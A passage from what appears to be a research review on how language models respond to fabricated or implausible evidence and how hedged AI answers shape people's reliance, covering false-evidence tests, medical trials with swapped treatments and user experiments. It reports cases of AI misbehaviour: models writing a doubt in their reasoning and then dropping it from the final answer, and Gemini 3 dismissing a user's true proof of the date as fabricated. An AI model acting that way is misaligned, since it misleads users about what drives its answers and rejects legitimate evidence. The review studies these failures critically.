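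It is difficult to say how much the ratings for the hard claims should have risen. The claims came from news stories, and a model may have had no information about the events except what the researchers supplied. The right rating would then depend on how often evidence of this kind turns out to be fabricated, and the test provides no such figure. A rating of 3.91 might be sensible for a model that is given mostly genuine news, but it would be much too high for one that screens social media posts during an election.

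The rating scale also can't show whether a model doubted the evidence. The models rated only the claim, so a 4 could mean "this is probably true" or "this would probably be true if the documents are genuine, which I can't check". A person reading the second reply would know to check the documents. A single rating mixes direct uncertainty, which is about the claim, with indirect uncertainty, which is about the evidence behind it.

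Qwen-turbo accepted false evidence more readily when it reasoned step by step. With false evidence, its ratings were 23% higher with reasoning than without, though with no evidence they were slightly lower. Wan and colleagues suspect that reasoning models prioritize consistency with the material they are given over checking it against their existing knowledge. This explanation is plausible but rests on one model. The same pattern would appear if reasoning helped the model use evidence better, in which case reasoning would also improve its performance whenever the evidence was true.

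### What a warning changed

Wan and colleagues then tried putting a warning in front of the evidence. A second model, the analyst, read each item and described what it was trying to make readers believe and how, for example by quoting selectively. The first model then read the description before the evidence. These are the average ratings for hard claims:

| Model rating the claims | Claim alone | False evidence, no warning | Warning by GPT-4.1 | Warning by GPT-5 | Warning by Qwen2.5-72B |
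|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 3.91 | 2.81 | 3.37 | 3.51 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.39 | 4.07 | 3.00 | 3.49 | 3.59 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 3.85 | 2.99 | 3.44 | 3.52 |
| Qwen-turbo | 2.03 | 4.05 | 2.71 | 3.36 | 3.45 |

GPT-4.1's warnings removed between 56% and 67% of the rise that the false evidence had caused. However, GPT-4.1 had also written that evidence, and Wan and colleagues think a model may be especially good at spotting patterns like its own. The other two analysts' warnings removed between 20% and 35% of the rise, which is a better guide to how well warnings would work against false evidence from another source.

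The larger problem is that all 4,800 claims were false, so any warning that made the models more doubtful counted as an improvement. Before using the method, the researchers checked that GPT-5 could identify the purpose of the evidence, and it correctly classified about 99% of the items as supporting the claim. But genuine evidence also supports claims, so a warning that "this memo is meant to convince you that the batch is bad" would be accurate whether the laboratory or a forger had written the memo, and could make a model doubt both versions equally.

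### Medical trials with the treatment changed

A second study from January 2026 used evidence that was much easier to recognise as wrong. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, started with 203 questions from Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of medical trials. Each question compares a treatment with an alternative, and each comes with enough trial evidence for experts to have reached a clear answer. The researchers made four altered versions of each question and its trial reports by replacing the name of the treatment with:

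- a made-up word, such as "blirbex"
- a real treatment for some other condition
- an everyday object, such as a bowling ball or a SIM card
- a poison or an illegal drug, such as mustard gas or heroin

They had to drop three of the last kind, leaving 809 items. In one of them, according to the trial report, 80% of people offered a "ladder" had started HIV treatment within a year, compared with 72% of the others. Nine models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B, classified the outcome as higher, lower, no different or uncertain.

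Without trial reports, the models answered "uncertain" more often about the altered treatments, so they had some ability to recognise those treatments as implausible. Once they had the reports, they mostly gave the answers that the original trials supported. Telling them to act as an experienced clinician made no difference.

Mo and colleagues also instructed the models to be sceptical, questioning whether each claim was plausible and leaning towards "uncertain" if the evidence seemed weak or implausible. This produced more "uncertain" answers, but the models still didn't distinguish altered treatments from real ones very well. For every model, the average rate of "uncertain" answers was less than 13 percentage points higher for altered treatments than for real ones. A model that answered "uncertain" for 30% of the altered reports would therefore have done so for more than 17% of the genuine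 ones, even though the genuine evidence was good enough for experts to reach a conclusion.

Few of the models' responses contained an explicit statement that a treatment made no sense, even without trial reports, and almost none did when the models had the reports. For everyday objects, often more than 80% of the responses without reports contained at least an indirect sign of doubt, but the share dropped sharply when the reports were present. For poisons and illegal drugs, up to 80% of the responses with reports showed no hesitation.

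Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified the responses. Its labels matched those of human judges for 90% of a sample of 70, but it identified only 14 of the 19 responses that expressed doubt indirectly. The models may therefore have expressed doubt somewhat more often than these figures suggest.

### Whether the models should have objected

The right response depends on which of the four kinds of replacement was used. New drugs often have names that look made up, so a model that reads a careful trial of "blirbex" has little reason to think it is fake. A known medicine can also turn out to work for another condition. Doubting the evidence would be excessive in many of these cases, so the failures that matter are those with everyday objects and dangerous substances.

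Even there, a model might be interpreting the task correctly. The prompt asked for an answer based on the articles supplied, which is what someone marking a reading test would want. "Ladder" could also be the name of a programme, since medical researchers often use acronyms as names. Anthropic's constitution allows answers of this kind when the context makes the assumption clear. For example, Claude can explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works. But the constitution also advises care where an answer could lead to harm, as with alternative medicine, and this clearly applies to a report that heroin helps patients.

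Mo and colleagues object that the models they tested seem to draw no line between following the evidence and questioning it, though they don't claim to know where that line should be. A reply could give both the answer and a warning: "According to these reports, the outcome was better with heroin, but heroin is a dangerous drug and I suspect an error in the text."

Two other attempts to produce such warnings had limited success. In one, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged implausible or dangerous evidence before the main model read it. In the other, the main model first answered from its own knowledge, then received that answer alongside the reports. Both methods made the models mention problems more often and slightly raised the number of "uncertain" answers, but the models still tended to follow the evidence. The researchers tried these methods only on two small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters,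 so larger models might respond better to the warnings.

### Doubt that doesn't reach the answer

Sometimes a model wrote down a doubt and then explained it away. In one response about a surgical trial that mentioned a SIM card, a model suggested that the term might refer to a flat, possibly absorbable material. It had evidently detected that the SIM card was out of place, but it reinterpreted the term to fit the trial and continued. In a rarer and better kind of response, a model pointed out that cocaine wouldn't be part of an HIV treatment and questioned whether the article was reliable.

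This matters because many people read only a model's final answer. If the reasoning contains "the letterhead looks wrong, but I'll assume the memo is genuine" and the answer contains only "withdraw the batch", the pharmacist never learns about the letterhead. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude's final response should not contradict a completed reasoning process, and its visible reasoning should reflect what really drives its behaviour. Omitting a serious doubt from the reply would seem to break the first rule, though omitting passing thoughts would not.

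To find when such doubts fade, Mo and colleagues examined what happened inside one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, as it read trial reports that presented a "toaster" as a treatment. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers that changes with the surrounding text. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell the lists for treatments from those for everyday objects, then applied it to each mention of "toaster". After about six mentions, the classifier consistently labelled the toaster as a treatment. This didn't happen when the model read random sentences from other medical trials with "toaster" inserted.

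The researchers interpret this as the model losing what it knew about toasters. More generously, the model may have worked out how the text used the word, as a human reader would on learning that "Toaster" was the name of a trial. The classifier can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a doubt that is strong at the first mention may weaken by the time the model writes its answer, which is a reason to have the model record any concerns about a document before summarising it.

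Doubts of this kind are also hard to detect from outside. Where Mo and colleagues could see a model's answer probabilities, the chosen answer typically had a probability above 90%, whether the trial was about a real drug or a poison. Training a model to match its hedges to these probabilities would therefore have made it sound equally sure about both.

Both January studies tested models that are no longer the newest, so their exact figures may not apply to current models. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT stopped offering GPT-5 in February 2026, and several newer versions have followed. But neither study gives much reason to expect general improvements in models to remove the problem. Given the same false evidence on MisBelief, GPT-5 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5-turbo on hard claims, scoring 3.91 against 4.07, where lower is better. In the medical study, larger models and reasoning models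 were hardly more sensitive to absurd treatments than smaller ones.

### Doubting what is true

A model can also reject true evidence. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reported that Google's Gemini 3 had refused to accept that the year was 2025 and had dismissed his proof as fabricated. It accepted the date after he realised that its web search was off and switched it on.

People go on using a model for months or years after the newest text it was trained on, so it should treat a date later than that text as normal. Dismissing the proof as well was the more serious mistake, because if a model treats every document that contradicts it as a forgery, no document can change its answer, however good the evidence is. A reasonable answer would have been "I can't confirm today's date without a search, but I have no particular reason to doubt yours".

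This single conversation became known because it was funny, so it can't show how often models make the mistake. But the same error could easily occur with ordinary documents. Suppose the pharmacist's memo names a laboratory that opened last year, or a drug approved last month. A model that has never encountered the name might take it as a sign of forgery and wrongly discredit a genuine warning, and the pharmacist might then dispense a bad batch.

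The medical study gives a limited measure of misplaced doubt because it included the original, unaltered trials. Under the sceptical instruction, every "uncertain" answer to a question about those trials was a mistake by the experts' standard. This helps test the common advice to tell a chatbot to be critical, since the instruction can make a model doubt more without making it better at telling good evidence from bad.

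### Counting both errors

A test that contains only false material can't detect this problem. A system that replied "I can't verify this document" to every document would get full marks for catching forgeries, even though the pharmacist would learn nothing from its warnings.

In an invented example, a hospital receives 1,000 memos, 50 of them forged. System A flags 90% of the forged memos and 60% of the genuine ones as doubtful, while System B flags 70% and 10%.

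| | Forgeries doubted | Forgeries missed | Genuine memos doubted | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 45 | 5 | 570 | 7% |
| System B | 35 | 15 | 95 | 27% |

System A would rank first on a test made up entirely of forgeries. On the full set of memos, it catches ten more forgeries but also gives 475 more false warnings. It is therefore the better choice only if missing a forgery does more harm than about 48 false warnings. If each warning leads to a ten-minute phone call, the extra false warnings take up 79 hours. A hospital might accept that for a cancer drug but not for hand cream. Staff who found that 93% of the warnings were wrong would probably stop making the calls, and System A would lose its advantage.

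The test should also include true and false claims in both genuine and forged documents, with separate questions about the document and the claim. In MisBelief, the evidence was always fabricated and the claim always false, so a model could have scored perfectly by assuming that every claim in a forged document was false.

Counting warnings ignores the degrees of doubt that models can express. A better measure is to ask for the probability that each memo is genuine and calculate the Brier score (lower is better). A system that always answered 50% would score 0.25. But because forgeries are rare in this hospital, a system that answered 95% for every memo, without reading any, would get an apparently excellent score of about 0.05. Researchers should therefore compare a system's score with the score from that strategy, or include enough forgeries that the strategy scores badly.

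Finally, someone has to read what the model says it is uncertain about. When Mo and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini whether heroin affected the risk of feeding problems, without giving it any trial reports, it answered "uncertain" because it had no study data. Anyone who only counted "uncertain" answers would record this one as suitable caution, although it didn't point out that heroin does not belong among the treatments.

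## Experiments on people who read hedged answers from AI

People over-rely on an AI system when they accept its wrong advice and under-rely when they reject its right advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured these mistakes from people's decisions, not just from their stated trust. Remedies such as explanations helped in seven of the studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six.

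Hedging is one possible remedy for over-reliance on AI. But if a hedge makes people less willing to accept right and wrong answers alike, it only replaces over-reliance with under-reliance. Telling a pharmacist "I'm not sure this memo is genuine" is useful only if it reduces reliance on forged memos more than on genuine ones.

### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions that few lay people could answer. Everyone could search the web, and three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which got four of the eight questions wrong. One of these three groups saw answers without hedges. For the other two, a random half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but ...") and impersonal for the other ("It's not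 clear, but ...").

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Willingness to use the system (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 81% | 64% | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges | 75% | 73% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges | 78% | 68% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58% | 74% | – |

People who read first-person hedges agreed with the system less often than people who read plain answers, and they got more questions right. Both differences were statistically significant. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could have been due to chance. People who had no AI did at least as well as any other group, which isn't surprising because the system was wrong half the time.

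Kim and colleagues conclude that the precise wording matters. Their results clearly support this for willingness to use the system, but not for agreement or accuracy, on which the two hedged groups didn't differ reliably. The impersonal form lowered agreement with the answers it introduced from 85% to 71%, while the first-person form lowered it only from 79% to 73%, a drop that could have been due to chance. Perhaps "I'm not sure" made people warier of the system as a whole. When the system gave a wrong answer without a hedge, 44% of the first-person group still answered correctly, compared with 33% of both the impersonal group and the plain group.

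Participants also explained why they thought the system had hedged. In the first-person group, 19 of 92 people blamed the system's own limitations, compared with 7 of 94 in the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often mentioned conflicting information or a hard question, but by a smaller margin. If this carries over to documents, "I'm not sure about this memo" may lead some readers to doubt the AI system when the problem is the memo. A few people thought the system hedged to avoid liability or to seem more human, much as listeners sometimes take a person's hedge as politeness.

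### What people infer from a fluent answer

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well users can judge a model's uncertainty from its answers. In their first experiment, 122 Americans each read 40 answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' confidence, calculated from token probabilities. When a right answer was paired with a wrong one, the models' confidence was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time, but people's estimates were higher for it only 59% or 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. People also overestimated how often the models were right.

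In a second experiment, with 179 people, each answer began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. People gave higher estimates of the chance that an answer was right as the wording became more confident, so they understood the order of the three phrases. Longer explanations also raised their estimates, but didn't make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A long explanation after "I am not sure" may therefore weaken the warning.

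The wording in this experiment didn't depend on the model's confidence. To find out what faithful hedges would do, the researchers kept only the estimates where the wording happened to match that confidence. In that subset, people were better at judging whether the model's answers were right, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. They followed the model 82% of the time, and when they chose a different answer they were right only 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. They could tell when to doubt the model but didn't know which answer to choose instead. Doubt is more useful to a pharmacist reading a memo, because a laboratory test can settle the question.

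### Strong, medium and weak doubt

Small differences in wording can have large effects when readers have little else to go on. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested phrases in simulated trivia tasks with 25 people per experiment. Only 4% relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 80% for "I'm pretty certain it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". The difference between "pretty sure" and "pretty certain" is seven people, so it may be due to chance, but the difference between the first phrase and the last is certainly real.

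This 4% is far below the 73% who agreed with the medical answers that began "I'm not sure, but". But those answers came with a paragraph of text and links, and many people would have reached the same conclusion without the system, as 58% of the group with no AI did. The word "maybe" probably mattered as well. How much people rely on answers with the same opening words can therefore vary widely, depending on what follows.

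An AI system might do best by expressing moderate doubt. In an experiment with 156 people who played Codenames, a word-guessing game, with a simulated AI assistant, medium uncertainty produced more trust, more satisfaction and better performance than either high or low uncertainty, whether or not the assistant was accurate. This result is of limited use as a guide to wording, because a system that always sounded moderately unsure would do well by these measures even though users couldn't tell from its wording which answers to doubt.

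*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment, in which 5,151 American users of generative AI each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question. The question was about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug, and the answer was either right or wrong. Most participants also saw high or low confidence expressed as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence. Participants then rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

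Perceived accuracy averaged 3.77 for answers marked as high confidence and 3.62 for those marked as low confidence, a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation. The low rating reduced perceived accuracy by similar amounts for right and wrong answers, so it made people slightly more doubtful but no better at spotting errors. This was a hard test for any warning, because each participant saw only one answer and couldn't learn how reliable the chatbot's ratings were.

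Warren and colleagues also told participants afterwards whether the answer had been right, which most trials of uncertainty wording don't do. Trust rose by 0.45 points on average when the answer was right and fell by 1.42 when it was wrong. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell more after high confidence (0.57 points) than after low confidence (0.41). Part of that difference arises because trust in the high-confidence answers started higher, but the result still fits the argument that a confident error later reduces trust more than an early admission of doubt.

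The same researchers interviewed eight users and found that they understood "confidence" in different ways. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked its answer. Several switched between meanings during the interview. A pharmacist who sees "Confidence: 50%" under a summary of the memo could reasonably think the summary is half faithful to the memo.

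### Selective and general caution

In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues counted right and wrong advice separately to see whether hedges work differently for each. The clearest evidence comes from *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), which tested both accurate and inaccurate hedges. In its puzzle task, a person describes a piece, and an AI system finds and places it. The person can't see the pieces, so the system may choose the wrong piece for "the pink one" without anyone noticing.

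The researchers showed 210 British residents recorded exchanges of this kind, in which the system chose correctly only 36% of the time. Participants, in groups of about 42, decided whether to accept each placement or intervene. One group saw the system's original messages, and another saw them with a precise description of the chosen piece. For a third group, the researchers added hedges to about half of the wrong placements and none of the right ones. For a fourth, they added hedges wherever the model's stated beliefs were spread widely over the pieces.

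| Message | Right advice: accepted / rejected | Wrong advice: accepted / rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, first-person group: answer without a hedge | 92% / 8% | 56% / 44% |
| Same group: answer with a hedge | 89% / 11% | 48% / 52% |
| Impersonal group: answer without a hedge | 95% / 5% | 67% / 33% |
| Same group: answer with a hedge | 83% / 17% | 52% / 48% |
| Poelitz and colleagues: original message | 79% / 21% | 78% / 22% |
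| Description of the piece | 79% / 21% | 57% / 43% |
| Description, with hedges on wrong placements only | 74% / 26% | 36% / 64% |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% / 40% | 50% / 50% |

In the puzzle study, "rejected" includes asking the system to explain its choice or giving it a more specific instruction.

The medical hedges appear to have made people more cautious in general, rather than selectively wary of wrong answers. The first-person hedge reduced the odds of accepting an answer by about 30%, whether the answer was right or wrong. The impersonal hedge reduced the odds by 73% for right answers and 47% for wrong ones. Acceptance of wrong answers fell by more percentage points than acceptance of right ones, but percentage points can mislead here because when 92% of people accept an answer, few of them are close to changing their minds. General caution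 is the expected result, since the researchers had placed the hedges at random.

General caution still helped in that experiment because half of the answers were wrong. If the effects in percentage points stayed the same, first-person hedges placed at random would raise users' accuracy only if more than about 26% of the system's answers were wrong, and impersonal hedges only if more than about 43% were. Below those rates, the hedges would lower accuracy. Hedging also helps more with yes-or-no questions, because anyone who rejects a wrong "yes" has the right answer. In another experiment, with four options per question, hedging wrong answers didn't improve performance.

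Some evidence does favor first-person hedging. Overall, the first-person group accepted about 52% of the system's wrong answers, compared with 67% in the plain group, and accepted right answers at least as often. Occasional hedges may have prompted people to check answers, which helps them tell right from wrong even if the hedges don't track correctness. Members of the first-person group reported doing their own web search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. Poelitz and colleagues say that hedging didn't improve accuracy in this experiment, but first-person hedging raised it by nine points.

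The effect of hedging depended heavily on which placements were hedged. When only wrong placements were hedged, acceptance of them fell from 59% to 34%. The model's own uncertainty was a poor guide to its errors, and when the researchers used it to decide what to hedge, 31% of the hedged placements were right. Acceptance of those right placements fell from 87% to 49%. The groups were small, so the overall difference between hedges based on the model's uncertainty and no hedges could have been due to chance. But people were much worse at telling right placements from wrong ones with those hedges than with the accurate ones, a statistically significant difference.

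A hedge therefore makes people less likely to accept an answer, whether it is right or wrong. It helps them reject wrong answers if the system hedges mainly on those, or if the hedge prompts them to check and they have the means to do so. Measurements of faithfulness and calibration give little reason to think that current models hedge in the right places.

The description alone reduced acceptance of wrong placements by 21 points without affecting acceptance of right ones, although it expressed no doubt. It worked because people could compare it with what they had asked for. A memo could do the same by repeating details that the pharmacist can check, such as the batch number, the date and the name of the laboratory.

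### What people question in real conversations

In experiments, people know that someone is studying how they judge the answers. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, looked at ordinary use instead, analysing 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message from two public collections of conversations. In 368,644 pairs, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation. A language model classified these replies as accepting the answer, checking it ("What is your source?") or challenging it with an objection or correction.

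Users checked or challenged answers 28.7% of the time and otherwise carried on. Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. Among conversations with at least five such exchanges, users questioned about 71% or more of the answers in the tenth with the most questioning. These conversations were most common in technical help (14%) and information seeking (12%), and least common in writing (5%).

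Uncertain wording made little difference to what users did next. With it, the ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 4% higher. For example, if 15 users in 100 checked, 14 challenged and 71 accepted without such wording, about 16 would check and 14 would challenge with it. In technical help, uncertain wording went with slightly more checking but less challenging, perhaps because users have less reason to object to a chatbot's claim when it is tentative.

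Even this small association may not be an effect of the hedge. Chatbots probably hedge more on hard questions, and users would probably ask more about those anyway. Biswas and Lin adjusted for the topic, the length of the answer and the model, but they couldn't adjust for how hard the question was.

The answers often gave users little to check. About 32% of them appealed to research, reports, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The published records may have lost some links.

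Such records show what people type, but not what they believe. A pharmacist who reads a warning, closes the chat and rings the laboratory doesn't appear in the data, because the study needed a next message. One who returns with another question counts as having accepted the answer, even if they rang the laboratory first or silently disbelieved it. The records also don't show whether the answers were right, so researchers can't tell sensible acceptance from over-reliance. The researchers detected uncertainty with lists of phrases, which can't separate a chatbot's doubt about its own answer from doubt about a document the user pasted in.

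### Doubt about a document that the user supplied

None of the experiments reviewed here tested a chatbot that doubted evidence its user had supplied. The puzzle study came close, but its system was unsure what the user's writing meant, not whether it was true. One of the low-confidence messages in Warren and colleagues' experiment warned that not all sources agreed, but the chatbot had found those sources itself. Readers in both experiments had to judge the system's work, whereas the pharmacist has to judge a memo, a batch and the system's opinion of the memo. The pharmacist may also be reluctant to hear doubts about a document they chose to rely on.

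An experiment could test this directly with the pharmacist's task. A computer would decide at random whether each batch was bad and whether each memo was genuine, using known probabilities. Participants would learn that 30% of the plant's batches are bad and would then read a memo that records a failure. With the error rates used earlier for the purity test and the forger, three kinds of memo would have these correct answers:

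| Chance that the memo is genuine, before reading its content | Chance that it is genuine, given that it records a failure | Chance that the batch is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 93% | 76% |
| 60% | 50% | 55% |
| 10% | 7% | 33% |

The AI system would know these probabilities, and the experiment would assign each participant at random to one way of wording them. For the middle memo, the wordings might be:

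- no comment
- "I'm doubtful about this."
- "I'm not sure this memo is genuine."
- "It's unclear whether this memo is genuine."
- "There is about a 50% chance that this memo is genuine."
- the previous sentence, followed by "Allowing for that, I put the chance of a bad batch at about 55%."

The other two memos would need equivalent statements of greater trust and greater doubt. The replies should be about the same length, because Steyvers and colleagues found that length has an effect. Another group would see the doubts attached to memos at random, to show how much of any benefit comes from general caution.

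Participants would then answer three questions: how likely the memo is to be genuine, how likely the batch is to be bad, and whether they would dispense the medicine, hold the batch or ring the laboratory. The third memo gives the clearest test, because anyone who puts the chance of a bad batch below 30% has treated doubt about the memo as evidence against its claim. Some participants should answer only one question, because people who see the memo and batch questions together could learn from them a distinction that the wording had failed to convey.

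A game could use points to give each memo a different best action. Suppose players lose 100 points for dispensing a bad batch or holding a good one, and 10 points for making a call that reveals whether the memo is genuine. The best choice on average is then to hold after the first memo, call after the second and dispense after the third. Equal penalties for the two errors would be wrong for real medicine, but they would make players who always call as easy to identify as those who never do.

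The call should be a button on the page so that researchers can record it, because self-reports are unreliable here. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, people said they had used the linked sources for about twice as many answers as they had clicked links for. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), which compares uncertainty shown for words, reasoning steps and whole answers, similarly gives participants a search panel inside the experiment.

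The main result should be how much readers of the same wording differ, reported alongside their average. Measuring that spread takes more people. If the answers follow a bell curve, 200 people per wording would almost always be enough to distinguish a standard deviation of 15 points from one of 20. With groups of 42, as in the puzzle study, the experiment would miss that difference about half the time. Repeating the experiment with working pharmacists would also be worthwhile, because 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices, who may not know that a laboratory can confirm whether it sent a memo.
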